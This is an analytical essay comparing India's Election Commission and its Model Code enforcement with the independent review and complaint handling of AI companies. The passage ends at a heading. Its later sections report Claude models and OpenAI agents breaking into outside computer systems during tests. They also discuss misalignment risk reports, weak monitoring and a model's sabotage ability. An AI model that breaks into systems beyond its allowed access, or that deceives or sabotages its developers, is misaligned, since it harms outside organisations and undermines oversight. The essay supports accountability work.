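T. N. Seshan became Chief Election Commissioner in December 1990, after reaching the top post in the civil service. The Commission has about 300 permanent staff today and has never had a police force, so to make a minister obey, Seshan had to use its role in running the election.

Seshan's bluntest method was to stop a poll, as he did in the spring of 1993 with a by-election for the Haryana state assembly seat of Kalka, due on 19 May. A candidate went to the High Court on 29 April, and the same day, without hearing the Commission, the court ordered the election to continue. The Commission appealed, and the Supreme Court of India's *Chief Election Commissioner Vs. Sat Pal* (1993) set that order aside on 5 May. The Supreme Court judges thought it inappropriate to decide a matter with such far-reaching consequences after hearing only one side.

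The judges sent the case back to the High Court without deciding whether Seshan had been right, and their short order does not give his reasons. The case is therefore good evidence that the Commission could stop a poll and keep it stopped for a while, but not that a breach of the Model Code had justified doing so. Stopping a poll also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Voters in the seat go without a representative for longer, and honest candidates have to pay for a second campaign.

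On 2 August 1993 Seshan went much further and ordered that no election under the Commission's control would go ahead until the Union government recognised its powers. The dispute was over who controlled officials on election duty and whether the Commission could discipline them. This directly affects the Model Code, because a district officer who refuses to let a minister use a government car will probably work under that minister again after the election. The officer will refuse more readily if the Commission can punish officers who give in.

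Seshan's legal position on staff was fairly strong. Amendments to the election statute that took effect in 1989 had placed officials on election duty under the Commission's control and discipline during elections. But the boycott could not last, and several large states voted that November. The underlying dispute ended only in September 2000, almost four years after Seshan left office, when the Supreme Court recorded a settlement. The settlement lets the Commission suspend officials on election duty for insubordination or neglect and recommend further discipline to their superiors.

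Publicity worked even where the Commission had no formal power. During the 1993 state elections, the Commission accused Gulsher Ahmad, the governor of Himachal Pradesh, of campaigning for a son who was standing in another state. Ahmad resigned, although the Commission cannot dismiss a governor.

The Centre for Public Impact says Seshan bypassed politicians and appealed directly to voters. It cites a 1995 Times of India poll in which most respondents backed his interpretation of the code. One newspaper's poll is weak evidence about a mostly rural electorate, though politicians may have read it as a warning.

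### Was it Seshan?

The timing supports crediting Seshan, because the same text and the same Article 324 had little effect before his appointment and a large effect within three years of it. But several other things changed at about the same time.

Coalition politics explains why the code kept its force after Seshan left. No party won a majority in the Lok Sabha at any election from 1989 until 2014. Removing a Chief Election Commissioner takes a two-thirds vote in both Houses, which no government of the 1990s could have won without opposition votes. Parties that expected to spend time in opposition also had a reason to want a strong referee. Coalition politics explains the 1970s less well, since a fractious government collapsed in 1979, yet the Commission did little more than rewrite the code.

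The 1989 campaign was violent, and in May 1991 an assassin killed the former prime minister Rajiv Gandhi at a campaign stop. The Centre for Public Impact reports that the shock helped Seshan get many of the extra staff the Commission had asked for. They allowed the Commission to watch campaigns more closely by inspecting leaflets, listening to speeches and sending observers.

Private satellite television arrived in the early 1990s, and a fight between an official and a minister made a good story. It probably amplified the Commission's publicity, but few rural homes could receive it at first, and measurements of its effect on compliance are hard to find.

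The Supreme Court had supplied the legal basis for the Election Commission's power in 1977, and its 1993 order helped Seshan at Kalka. In October 1993 the government added two commissioners, which Seshan took as an attack and challenged in court. But in 1995 the Court upheld the change in *T. N. Seshan v. Union of India*, leaving the chief as one of three commissioners who would decide by majority. The judges also disapproved of how much publicity he had sought.

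The best evidence against the personal explanation is that the Commission continued to apply the Code after Seshan left in December 1996. His successor, M. S. Gill (no relation of the Punjab candidate), preferred to cooperate with politicians and said that the parties and the Commission could not exist without each other. But Gill also sent observers to every constituency, and the fax that applied the Model Code to the Punjab government went out on 30 December, less than three weeks after Seshan's departure.

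So Seshan probably explains why enforcement began when it did, and the weak governments, the new staff rules and the observers explain why it lasted. One country's history cannot settle the matter, because we don't know what would have happened in the 1990s under a less assertive chief. But it does suggest that a legal power can go unused for years if the person who holds it prefers not to use it.

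### An order by telephone

The Commission's new confidence also led it into trouble. On the morning of 4 September 1999, the day before parts of India voted, Election Commissioner J. M. Lyngdoh telephoned the official who ran elections in Haryana. The state's chief minister, Om Prakash Chautala, had been campaigning in the constituency of Bhiwani. Lyngdoh wanted him to return to the state capital and said that the Commission would otherwise have to take drastic action.

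The official passed this on to the chief minister's secretaries. The Commission also asked the state to provide a government aircraft for the journey, which the Model Code would normally have forbidden. Chautala left and did not vote the next day.

A resident of the state complained to the High Court, which took up the matter itself. Lyngdoh told the court that nobody had stopped Chautala from going home to vote and that the Commission had acted to keep the election fair. He did not explain what the chief minister had done wrong, and reserved any answer on the merits for later.

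In the Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Court on its own motion versus Union of India and others* (2000), Justice T. H. B. Chalapathi held that no authority may give oral orders, and that a written order must be specific and state its grounds. He noted that both offices had fax machines, so a written order could have been sent. He also said that the Commission "is not supposed to act as a super authority" and that Lyngdoh's conduct deserved condemnation. But he dismissed the petition because a court could not take up a prosecution of a commissioner for official acts without the central government's permission.

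Chalapathi's view that the call interfered with Chautala's right to vote is less convincing, because an instruction to return to the capital is not an instruction to stay there. Lyngdoh may have had a good reason for the call, since Indian law bans public election meetings in the 48 hours before polling closes. Nobody can tell, because the Commission gave no reason at the time or in court. The requirement to write orders down would have protected Lyngdoh as well as Chautala, and it takes a referee very little effort. The rebuke had no lasting effect on Lyngdoh's career, and the government made Lyngdoh Chief Election Commissioner in 2001.

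### Who picks the commissioners and who can remove them

For most of the Commission's history, the government of the day chose its members, including Seshan. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose them until Parliament passed a law. Parliament did so that December, and its law replaced the chief justice on the committee with a cabinet minister named by the prime minister.

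*Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026) reprints the new provisions. A search committee of the law minister, who heads it, and two senior civil servants draws up a list of five people. The three-member selection committee then recommends someone to the President, and may choose a person who is not on the list. The leader of the opposition sits only on the selection committee, where the government has two of the three votes.

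The law's defenders can fairly point out that the opposition had no vote before 2023 and that Article 324 leaves the method of appointment to Parliament. Its critics compare it with the committee the Supreme Court had set up. The petitioners challenging the law include the Association for Democratic Reforms, which campaigns for cleaner elections, and an official of the opposition Congress party (Mohanty, 2026, *SC forms 5-judge Constitution Bench to hear challenge to EC appointments law*).

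Two judges heard the challenge on five days between May and July 2026. The Attorney General first defended the law on its merits and then argued that a bench of at least five judges should decide the case. The petitioners objected that the government had not raised this in its written reply.

On 23 September the judges split over whether to send the case to a larger bench. Justice Satish Chandra Sharma wanted to, but Justice Dipankar Datta did not and gave a preliminary view of the law itself. According to The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026), Datta thought that the law might survive a direct challenge to the chief justice's exclusion but also had to pass a "perception test", because the Commission must look independent as well as be independent. He thought a minister nominated by the prime minister could not be expected to oppose him. According to Choudhury,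 in *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*, five judges under Justice M. M. Sundresh are due to start hearing the case on 8 December 2026. The law remains in force.

Seshan's example weakens the critics' case, since a government acting alone picked the fiercest chief the Commission has had. Protection from dismissal may matter more than the method of appointment. Hindustan Times' *Parliament for CEC, the CEC for ECs* (2026) points out that the other two commissioners have far less protection than the chief. They can outvote the chief but depend on the chief's goodwill. The Supreme Court reduced this dependence in 1995 by holding that a chief could not recommend their removal on a whim.

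The arrangement came under strain in 2026. The Hitavada's *Oppn to seek motion in Parlt for CEC’s removal* (2026) summarised an Indian Express report that the two other commissioners, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had recorded at least 14 objections in ten months to decisions they said were issued without their knowledge. Most of the dispute concerns a nationwide revision of the electoral rolls rather than the Model Code. The Commission replied that differing views are normal in any institution and that its orders follow the law.

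Opposition parties want to remove the chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, but have not come close to doing so. The Hitavada reported in September that a notice from 73 members of the upper house, dated 24 April, was still pending there. Rao (2026), in *250 MPs back “public impeachment” of CEC Gyanesh Kumar*, reports that the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, said on 31 October that both Houses had rejected the opposition's notices. The upper house may have rejected the April notice between the two reports, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

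Deccan Chronicle's *Fresh Motion To Remove CEC Will Follow Rules* (2026) reports that on 22 October the Speaker of the lower house said he would examine any new motion to remove the Chief Election Commissioner under the established procedure. The next chance to bring one is the winter session, which will last ten days from 21 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*.

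Kharge was speaking at a symbolic "public impeachment" on the lawn of the party president's residence, attended by about 250 opposition members. That is less than a third of Parliament, and removal needs two-thirds of those voting in each House. *INDIA bloc unanimously passes 'resolution' to 'impeach' Gyanesh Kumar* (The New Indian Express, 2026) lists the charges, which are allegations by political opponents and include conspiring to manipulate elections and overriding the other commissioners.

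The Supreme Court has not suspended Kumar either. Jain (2026), in *Supreme Court Refuses To Suspend CEC Gyanesh Kumar Ex Parte*, reports that on 5 October the Court declined to do so without hearing the other side but agreed to consider a petition against the Commission's decisions.

The rules that would have protected Seshan from an angry government now protect a chief election commissioner the opposition does not trust. The quarrel is about voter lists, but it also affects the Model Code, because the Commission's censure hurts a party only if voters believe the Commission is fair. A party that has spent months calling it corrupt can dismiss a censure as more proof of bias.

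### Who referees AI companies

The White House and Seoul commitments named no referee. Companies had outside testers before 2026, but that autumn two of the largest developers gave outsiders a place inside their companies.

Anthropic described its arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff members of METR, the non-profit that surveyed the companies' safety frameworks, have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

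OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study what happens inside models. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's terms look weaker on paper. Almost everything inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so the value of the right to publish depends on how OpenAI interprets "confidential". An assessor can refuse a request for delay, but one that hopes to take part in a second phase has a reason to agree. Redaction can matter even under Anthropic's narrower rule. METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report relied partly on examples that the public version left out, so readers had to trust METR's judgement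 of them.

Neither company appears to have a legal duty to host these particular assessors. Each can probably end the arrangement or let it lapse, subject to any agreed notice, though neither has announced such a term. The assessors can presumably leave too. Resigning publicly might be their strongest sanction, but it would end their access, so they could use it only once.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, whom a regulator stations inside a large bank. The METR staff have similar access but less power. A bank in the United States cannot remove its examiners, and their agency can fine it or order it to stop a practice. But examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, so METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner can.

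A company cannot dismiss the civil servants at a government testing institute, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons that a non-profit lacks. The British government set up its institute in November 2023. The American one, at the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. But both institutes started out depending on companies' consent for access, without any power to punish. Governments can also change an institute's priorities, and in 2025 both removed the word "safety" from their institute's name.

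| Referee | Independence | Access | Power to penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election Commission | Government majority on the selection committee, but the chief is very hard to remove | Borrows state officials and sends its own observers | Ranges from censure to withdrawing a party's recognition; can also stop a poll |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it and can presumably end the arrangement, but cannot veto its reports | Six people with access similar to employees' | None beyond publicity |
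| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose them, can presumably end the arrangement and can request delays | Within a scope agreed with each | None beyond publicity |
| British and American institutes, as founded | Independent of companies, answerable to ministers | What companies agreed to share | None |

The assessors may well have better access than the Commission, which learns about most campaigns from complaints and borrowed staff. But they have much less power over the companies they assess. Seshan could stop an election because the Commission ran elections, and every party needed one to win power. METR controls nothing that Anthropic needs to train or sell a model.

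Governments, cloud companies and chipmakers have leverage over AI companies, because governments buy AI systems and the others supply the computing power. A government could refuse to buy a model unless an embedded assessor had reported on it, much as India's Election Commission used its control of the poll to enforce the Model Code. This is an inference from the Indian experience. A cloud company that competes with its own customers would also make a poor referee.

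A company could make its assessor more independent without waiting for a government. Article 324 lets the government choose the Chief Election Commissioner but makes the Commissioner hard to dismiss, and a company could accept similar terms. It could choose its assessor and sign a three-year contract with a fixed scope, which it could end early only for a breach named in the contract, such as leaking model weights. If it did, it would have to publish its reasons, and the assessor could publish a reply. In return, the assessor would put in writing any finding that the company had broken a commitment, naming the commitment and giving the evidence, as the High Court told Lyngdoh to do.

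## Finding breaches and handling complaints

During an Indian election, the Election Commission learns of most breaches from photographs that ordinary people send from their phones and from formal complaints that parties make about their rivals. Officials usually deal with a photograph in under two hours, but a party's complaint can take weeks, especially when it concerns a national leader.

### A photograph and a flying squad

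People send their photographs through cVIGIL, the Commission's phone app. The Election Commission of India explained how it works in *Citizens join big time with EC to check electoral malpractices* (2024). A user who sees an illegal banner, for example, uses the app's camera to take a photo or video. The app adds the location and sends the report to a district control room, and a flying squad, a mobile team of officials, goes to the spot. Officials have 100 minutes to resolve the complaint. Users get a tracking number but can also report anonymously. To limit misuse, the app restricts where and when people can report and filters out duplicate and frivolous complaints.

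People use the app to report loudspeakers that are too loud or used too late, banners without permission, too many campaign vehicles, defaced property, displays of firearms and gifts to voters. A camera can capture nearly all of these, and a photograph often provides most of the evidence an official needs. A recording of a speech helps much less, because a flying squad cannot judge the likely effect of the words.

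The Model Code came into force for the 2024 election on 16 March. By 14 May, after four of the seven phases of voting, citizens had filed 422,432 complaints, according to the Election Commission of India's *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC* (2024). Officials had acted on 99.9 per cent of them and resolved 88.7 per cent in what the Commission called an "average time of less than 100 minutes". The whole 2019 election produced just over 142,000 complaints, according to *More than 400 Major MCC Related Complaints Filed by Political Parties* (2024), a review by the Indian data journalism site Factly.

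An average below 100 minutes is weaker than a promise to resolve every case in that time, though four days later the Commission described the same result as meeting the deadline. Even if every case counted in that result took less than 100 minutes, about 48,000 other complaints took longer. The squads also seem to have slowed down in the second month. The Election Commission of India's *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024) gives 268,080 complaints by 16 April, with 92 per cent resolved in the target time. Subtracting these from the May totals leaves about 154,000 complaints in the second month, of which roughly 83 per cent met the target. Voting began on 19 April, so the squads were probably sharing staff and vehicles with the polls.

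The Commission does not say how many of the reports turned out to be true. It credits the app with a "substantial reduction" in illegal hoardings and other local breaches, but it gives no count of hoardings. A rise in reports could also come from either more breaches or more people having the app. The figures are still good evidence that an enforcement body can get officials to the scene of small breaches quickly and on a very large scale.

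### A delegation, a notice and an order

A party that objects to a rival's speech usually complains to the Commission or to a state's chief electoral officer. By 14 May 2024 the commissioners had met 25 delegations from 16 parties. If they think a complaint calls for a response, they send a notice. The recipient replies in writing, and the Commission then decides. A senior official explained in Madhyamam's *Decision taken on 43 of 49 model code complaints*, a news report from the 2019 election, that the majority prevails if the commissioners disagree. One commissioner dissented in some cases that year.

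Complaints of this kind can bring quick, specific results. In 2024 Congress complained that a district official in Haryana was involved in a candidate's campaign, and the Commission had the official transferred. After Congress's Telangana branch complained about remarks at a press meeting, the Commission barred the president of a regional party from campaigning for 48 hours.

The Commission published running totals of these complaints in both years.

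| | 2019, during the voting | 2024, first month | 2024, first two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 49 | About 200 | About 425 |
| Acted on or closed | 43 (88%) | 169 (85%) | 400 (94%) |
| Breach found | 28 | No figure | No figure |
| From Congress | No figure | 59, of which 51 acted on | About 170 |
| From the BJP | No figure | 51, of which 38 acted on | About 95 |
| From others | No figure | 90, of which 80 acted on | About 160 |

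The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has governed India since 2014. The rise from 49 complaints to 425 probably exaggerates the change, because the 2024 totals include complaints to the states' chief electoral officers and the 2019 total may not. The two-month total for 2024 leaves out complaints about canvassing and requests for clarification.

### The complaints that stayed open

Despite the 94 per cent rate, major complaints from Congress and the BJP were still pending, according to the Commission's own note. Those it described were complaints by the two parties against each other, mostly about divisive statements by "top Star campaigners". A star campaigner is a leading speaker whom a party names to the Commission, and whose campaign travel is largely exempt from candidates' spending limits. By then the Commission had already censured the heads of two regional parties in Andhra Pradesh, but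 these complaints concerned speakers who address the whole country.

The rate gives every complaint the same weight. If the Commission had ruled on the 25 open cases first and left 25 complaints about local candidates waiting, it would still have reported 94 per cent. So the rate does not show whether an enforcer confronts the most powerful players or avoids them. Avoiding them may even raise the rate, since a complaint about a prime minister's speech takes more time and argument than one about a transfer.

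Delay also matters more in speech cases, because taking down a banner ends the breach, but a later order cannot undo a speech's effect on people who have already voted. According to Factly, the Commission sent notices to the presidents of both parties on 25 April and directions to them on 22 May. Four of the seven phases of voting took place in those 27 days. Speech cases need more time, since the accused must have a chance to reply and the Commission must give reasons. The High Court had rebuked it for giving none in the case of the 1999 telephone call. But both parties had replied by 14 May, and the Commission was still considering the matter then.

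The term "disposed of" also obscures outcomes, because the Commission uses it for any complaint it has closed, whether or not it found a breach. In 2019 it found breaches in 28 of the 43 cases, which suggests that it closed about a third without finding one. For 2024 it reported only that it had taken action "(or matter disposed)" in 400 cases, so readers cannot tell whether it upheld or rejected most of the complaints.

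The split by party is similarly hard to use. In the first month of 2024 the Commission acted on 75 per cent of the BJP's complaints, 86 per cent of Congress's and 89 per cent of the others'. The BJP's rate may have been lower because its complaints were weaker, so the figures do not rule out the opposition's charge that the Commission favours the BJP. Outsiders cannot check, because the Commission has not published the complaints. In May it stopped giving the party split for action taken and reported only who had complained.

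A public register would settle many of these arguments. *Election Commission says swift, impartial action ensured level playing field* (2024), an article in the Congress-linked newspaper National Herald, pointed out that the Commission had not put the nature of the complaints or the action taken on its website, although civil society groups had asked for this. In 2019 officials said the Commission posts a notice online once it finds a case to answer. A complaint it rejects before that stage therefore leaves no public notice. Factly, which has no obvious party loyalty, asked the Commission to write down a detailed procedure for handling and closing complaints.

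There is no register, so outsiders have kept their own tallies. The Law and Policy Research Institute (LAPRI), a non-profit in Bangalore, had filed 37 complaints by 12 May 2024, mostly about hate speech, disinformation and appeals to religion. SabrangIndia's *LAPRI files 37 complaints to authorities as on 12 May* reports that the authorities took no action on 19 of them and that police registered cases over five. It does not give the outcome of the other 13. At least 22 of the complaints were about BJP politicians or the party's Karnataka branch, including four against Prime Minister Narendra Modi and four against Amit Shah, the home minister.

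LAPRI chose which speeches to complain about, so its figures are not evidence of how the Commission treats complaints in general. But the Commission's total covers complaints "by various political parties and candidates", so it apparently leaves out LAPRI's. A charity's complaint about a prime minister could therefore go unanswered without lowering the Commission's 94 per cent figure.

### How a broken AI promise comes to light

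AI commitments have no equivalent of cVIGIL, because most of what they cover happens on a company's own computers. Outsiders can see a public release and whatever the company publishes with it, but not whether a model passed a test, who had access to it before release, or whether a safeguard was switched on. Breaches come to light through the company itself, outside reviewers, staff or watchdog groups.

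Companies sometimes disclose more than they have to. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models between February and July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

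A company can only disclose what it finds, though. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other case as serious.

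The fourth incident is a good argument for outside review, because Anthropic found it while preparing material for the reviewer. It also shows the weakness of counting self-reports, since Anthropic would have looked better if it had searched less carefully. A company that reports an incident also gets to describe it first. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, criticised Anthropic for a letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on the configuration mistake rather than on misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

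These incidents were failures, but nobody has ruled on whether any of them broke a written promise. The same is true of the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself revealed the break-in. The incident fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

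Staff know about many breaches before any outsider could. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the large developers. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement relies on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. A whistleblower takes a much larger risk than an anonymous cVIGIL user, because only a handful of people may know about a particular test, so the company can often guess who talked.

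### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the closest thing AI companies have to an inspection. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based this argument on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely. Other claims concerned the safeguards that would limit the harm.

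On 20 October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause such harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These doubts matter more than METR's agreement because the argument from limited capability gets weaker with each new model.

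The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before METR's staff got their employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic gave feedback, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after looking more closely at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is as close as METR came to alleging a breach, since a company that has crossed its own threshold without recognising it may owe safeguards it has not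 provided.

The public cannot easily check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did so to protect information that could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. So METR had much better access in November than in October but could show readers less of what it relied on.

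Reviews can change what a company publishes. An earlier review from May, METR (2026), found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The Election Commission publishes nothing comparable when it changes its position on a complaint.

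In these reviews, METR assessed whether risk was low and how good the evidence was. It was not ruling on a complaint, and nobody had asked it to decide whether Anthropic had kept a particular promise.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Watchdog groups do make that kind of allegation, usually by comparing a company's public documents with what it releases. The Midas Project tracks changes and breaches in AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. One concerned xAI, whose August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. An outsider could find the breach by comparing two published numbers, but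 the company still decided what the rule meant.

The group's best-known case began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, says this was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

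According to the Midas Project, the "High" classification required OpenAI to have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, and argued that this broke the law because SB 53 had made the company's promises to follow its own framework legally binding.

OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a "High" cybersecurity model required these safeguards. It explained that it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI told Fortune that tests and expert judgement had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that it was confident it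 had complied with the law (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 10 February 2026).

The dispute therefore had two parts, one about the wording and one about the model. Calvin read the documents and found the wording clear, and according to Gallagher, two other commentators on AI safety agreed. The Midas Project added a stronger point, that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI had written the framework, chosen the release date and supplied the interpretation that excused it.

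OpenAI's own evidence about the model was mixed. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It reported that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American government's testing centre had seen the model make continued progress on hard tasks for tens of hours. But the model still failed the hardest of these simulations and solved none of the challenges in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, found that it was much better at sabotage than its predecessors but rarely behaved deceptively.

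According to the system card, OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact, and this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way a full report on internal safeguards would require. If the Midas Project was right about the wording, OpenAI had more or less conceded that its safeguards fell short.

No authority appears to have ruled publicly on whether it was right. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but a representative told Fortune that the department could not confirm or deny any investigation. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

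The case went only halfway through the process India uses for complaints. The complainant produced documents and the company replied within days, faster than the parties did in the 2024 speech cases. But there was no referee to ask for the reply or issue an order. Although the Midas Project keeps a public record of its cases, the record cannot serve as a list of decisions because the Midas Project is the accuser.

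### What an AI complaints register should contain

A better system would need a register kept by someone other than the companies or their accusers. The list below is inferred from the gaps in the Indian figures and the cases above.

| Record | Why outsiders need it |
|---|---|
| Every complaint, including rejected ones, with its date and the model concerned | The Election Commission posts notices but has no public list of the complaints it rejects |
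| The exact wording of the promise on the day of the alleged breach | OpenAI explained its meaning only when it released the model |
| The company's reply and the date it arrived | Delay after a reply is the referee's responsibility |
| The result: breach, no breach, or wording too vague to decide | "Disposed of" covers all three |
| Written reasons, including any dissent | The next company and complainant can see how the referee reads a rule |
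| Evidence the company withheld, and whether the decision depended on it | METR already does this |
| Incidents the company reported itself, and how it found them | A company that searches harder should not look worse |
| Open cases, oldest first, with the company's name | A high closure rate can hide the biggest cases |

The third possible result, that the wording is too vague to decide, would be particularly useful. Two careful readers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements. A referee who had to choose between "breach" and "no breach" would often be guessing, and companies with vague promises would benefit. Recording the vagueness against the company would give it a reason to write clearer rules.

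Publishing everything could do harm. A rejected complaint can still damage a company, and rivals could file weak ones for that purpose, so the referee could leave out the company's name when it rejects a complaint at the first stage. It would still publish the promise at issue and its reasons for the rejection. Details of a security flaw could also help an attacker, so the referee would sometimes have to delay publishing them. It could still publish the date of the complaint and that a case was open, which would stop a company from making an awkward complaint disappear.

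*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a more basic objection, that talk of verification is ahead of the science because companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This is right about claims such as "the risk is low", and METR's reviews support it. It applies much less to a promise to publish a test result, restrict access to a model or install a safeguard before release. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute falls between these cases, because whether OpenAI had to install the safeguards depended on a model ability that it could not measure well. A register should keep the two kinds of question separate, so that a company cannot answer a complaint about a missing safeguard by citing a reviewer's view that the overall risk is low.

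## Penalising a breach, including one by the strongest party

When the Election Commission finds a breach of the Model Code, its response can range from a letter, which it sends often, to taking away a party's reserved symbol. In 1994 it gave itself the power to withdraw a party's recognition, but since then it appears to have gone only as far as suspending one small party's recognition, for not filing accounts.

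### From a letter to a lost symbol

The table runs roughly from mild to severe. Most of the cases come from the note the Election Commission of India published two months into the 2024 campaign.

| Penalty | A real case | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | In November 2023 the Commission advised K. Chandrashekar Rao, a regional party leader in Telangana, to follow the code after a campaign speech | Article 324 |
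| Notice | In April 2024 it gave Rao a few days to explain his insults to Congress leaders | Article 324 |
| Censure | In 2024 it censured Dilip Ghosh, a BJP member of Parliament, for remarks about West Bengal's chief minister | Article 324 |
| Campaign ban | In April 2024 it barred Randeep Surjewala of Congress from campaigning for 48 hours | Article 324 |
| Transfer of officials | In 2024 it removed the head of the Andhra Pradesh police | Article 324 and the 1951 election act |
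| Criminal complaint | In 2024 it ordered a police case against a West Bengal legislator who had threatened voters | The penal code and the 1951 act |
| Cancelled poll | In 2024 it ordered a fresh vote in Dahod, Gujarat, after Congress alleged that a gang had captured a polling booth | The 1951 act for a single polling station, Article 324 for a whole constituency |
| Suspension or withdrawal of recognition | In 2015 it suspended the National People's Party | Paragraph 16A |

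Rao's case went through several of these steps. The Commission had cautioned him in May 2019 and advised him again in 2023. At a press conference on 5 April 2024, he called Congress leaders "sons of dogs" and useless. A Congress official complained the next day. The Commission asked Telangana's chief electoral officer for a factual report, received a district official's transcript, and sent Rao a notice on 16 April that cited both earlier warnings. The Commission warned in the notice that it would presume he had nothing to say if he did not reply (Election Commission of India, 2024).

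On 1 May the Election Commission barred KCR from campaigning for 48 hours. The ban covered meetings, rallies, interviews and any public statement in print, broadcast or social media, according to The Hindu's *KCR barred from electioneering for 48 hours for making derogatory comments*. Telangana voted on 13 May, so a party that depended heavily on one speaker lost him for two of the last twelve days before the vote. Money cannot buy back those days, so the ban hurt more than a modest fine would have. The same penalty would do little harm to a national party with dozens of well-known speakers.

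The Commission is much less restrained with officials. In Andhra Pradesh alone it removed the police chief, the head of police intelligence, the police commissioner of Vijayawada and several district police chiefs, and transferred or suspended some lower-ranking officers. It also removed the head of the state's liquor corporation for failing to stop the use of liquor as an inducement. A governing party needs the help of officials to misuse the state, so a transfer can end a breach immediately. But the penalty falls on the official, and the minister who benefited may lose nothing.

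A criminal complaint can threaten a politician with prison, but usually long after the election. Investigators have been so slow with election cash cases that in August 2026 the Supreme Court gave them a one-year deadline. *Black Money In Elections Corrupts Democracy* (Anjum, 2026) reports that they may exceed it only if they record their reasons and send them to the Commission. Even an investigator who meets the deadline may finish a year after the candidate has taken the seat.

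The courts have also stopped the Commission from inventing penalties. In October 2020 the Commission stripped Kamal Nath, a former Congress chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, of his status as a star campaigner after repeated breaches. The Supreme Court stayed the order within days because the judges doubted that the Commission had the power to decide whom a party treats as its leaders.

### Paragraph 16A

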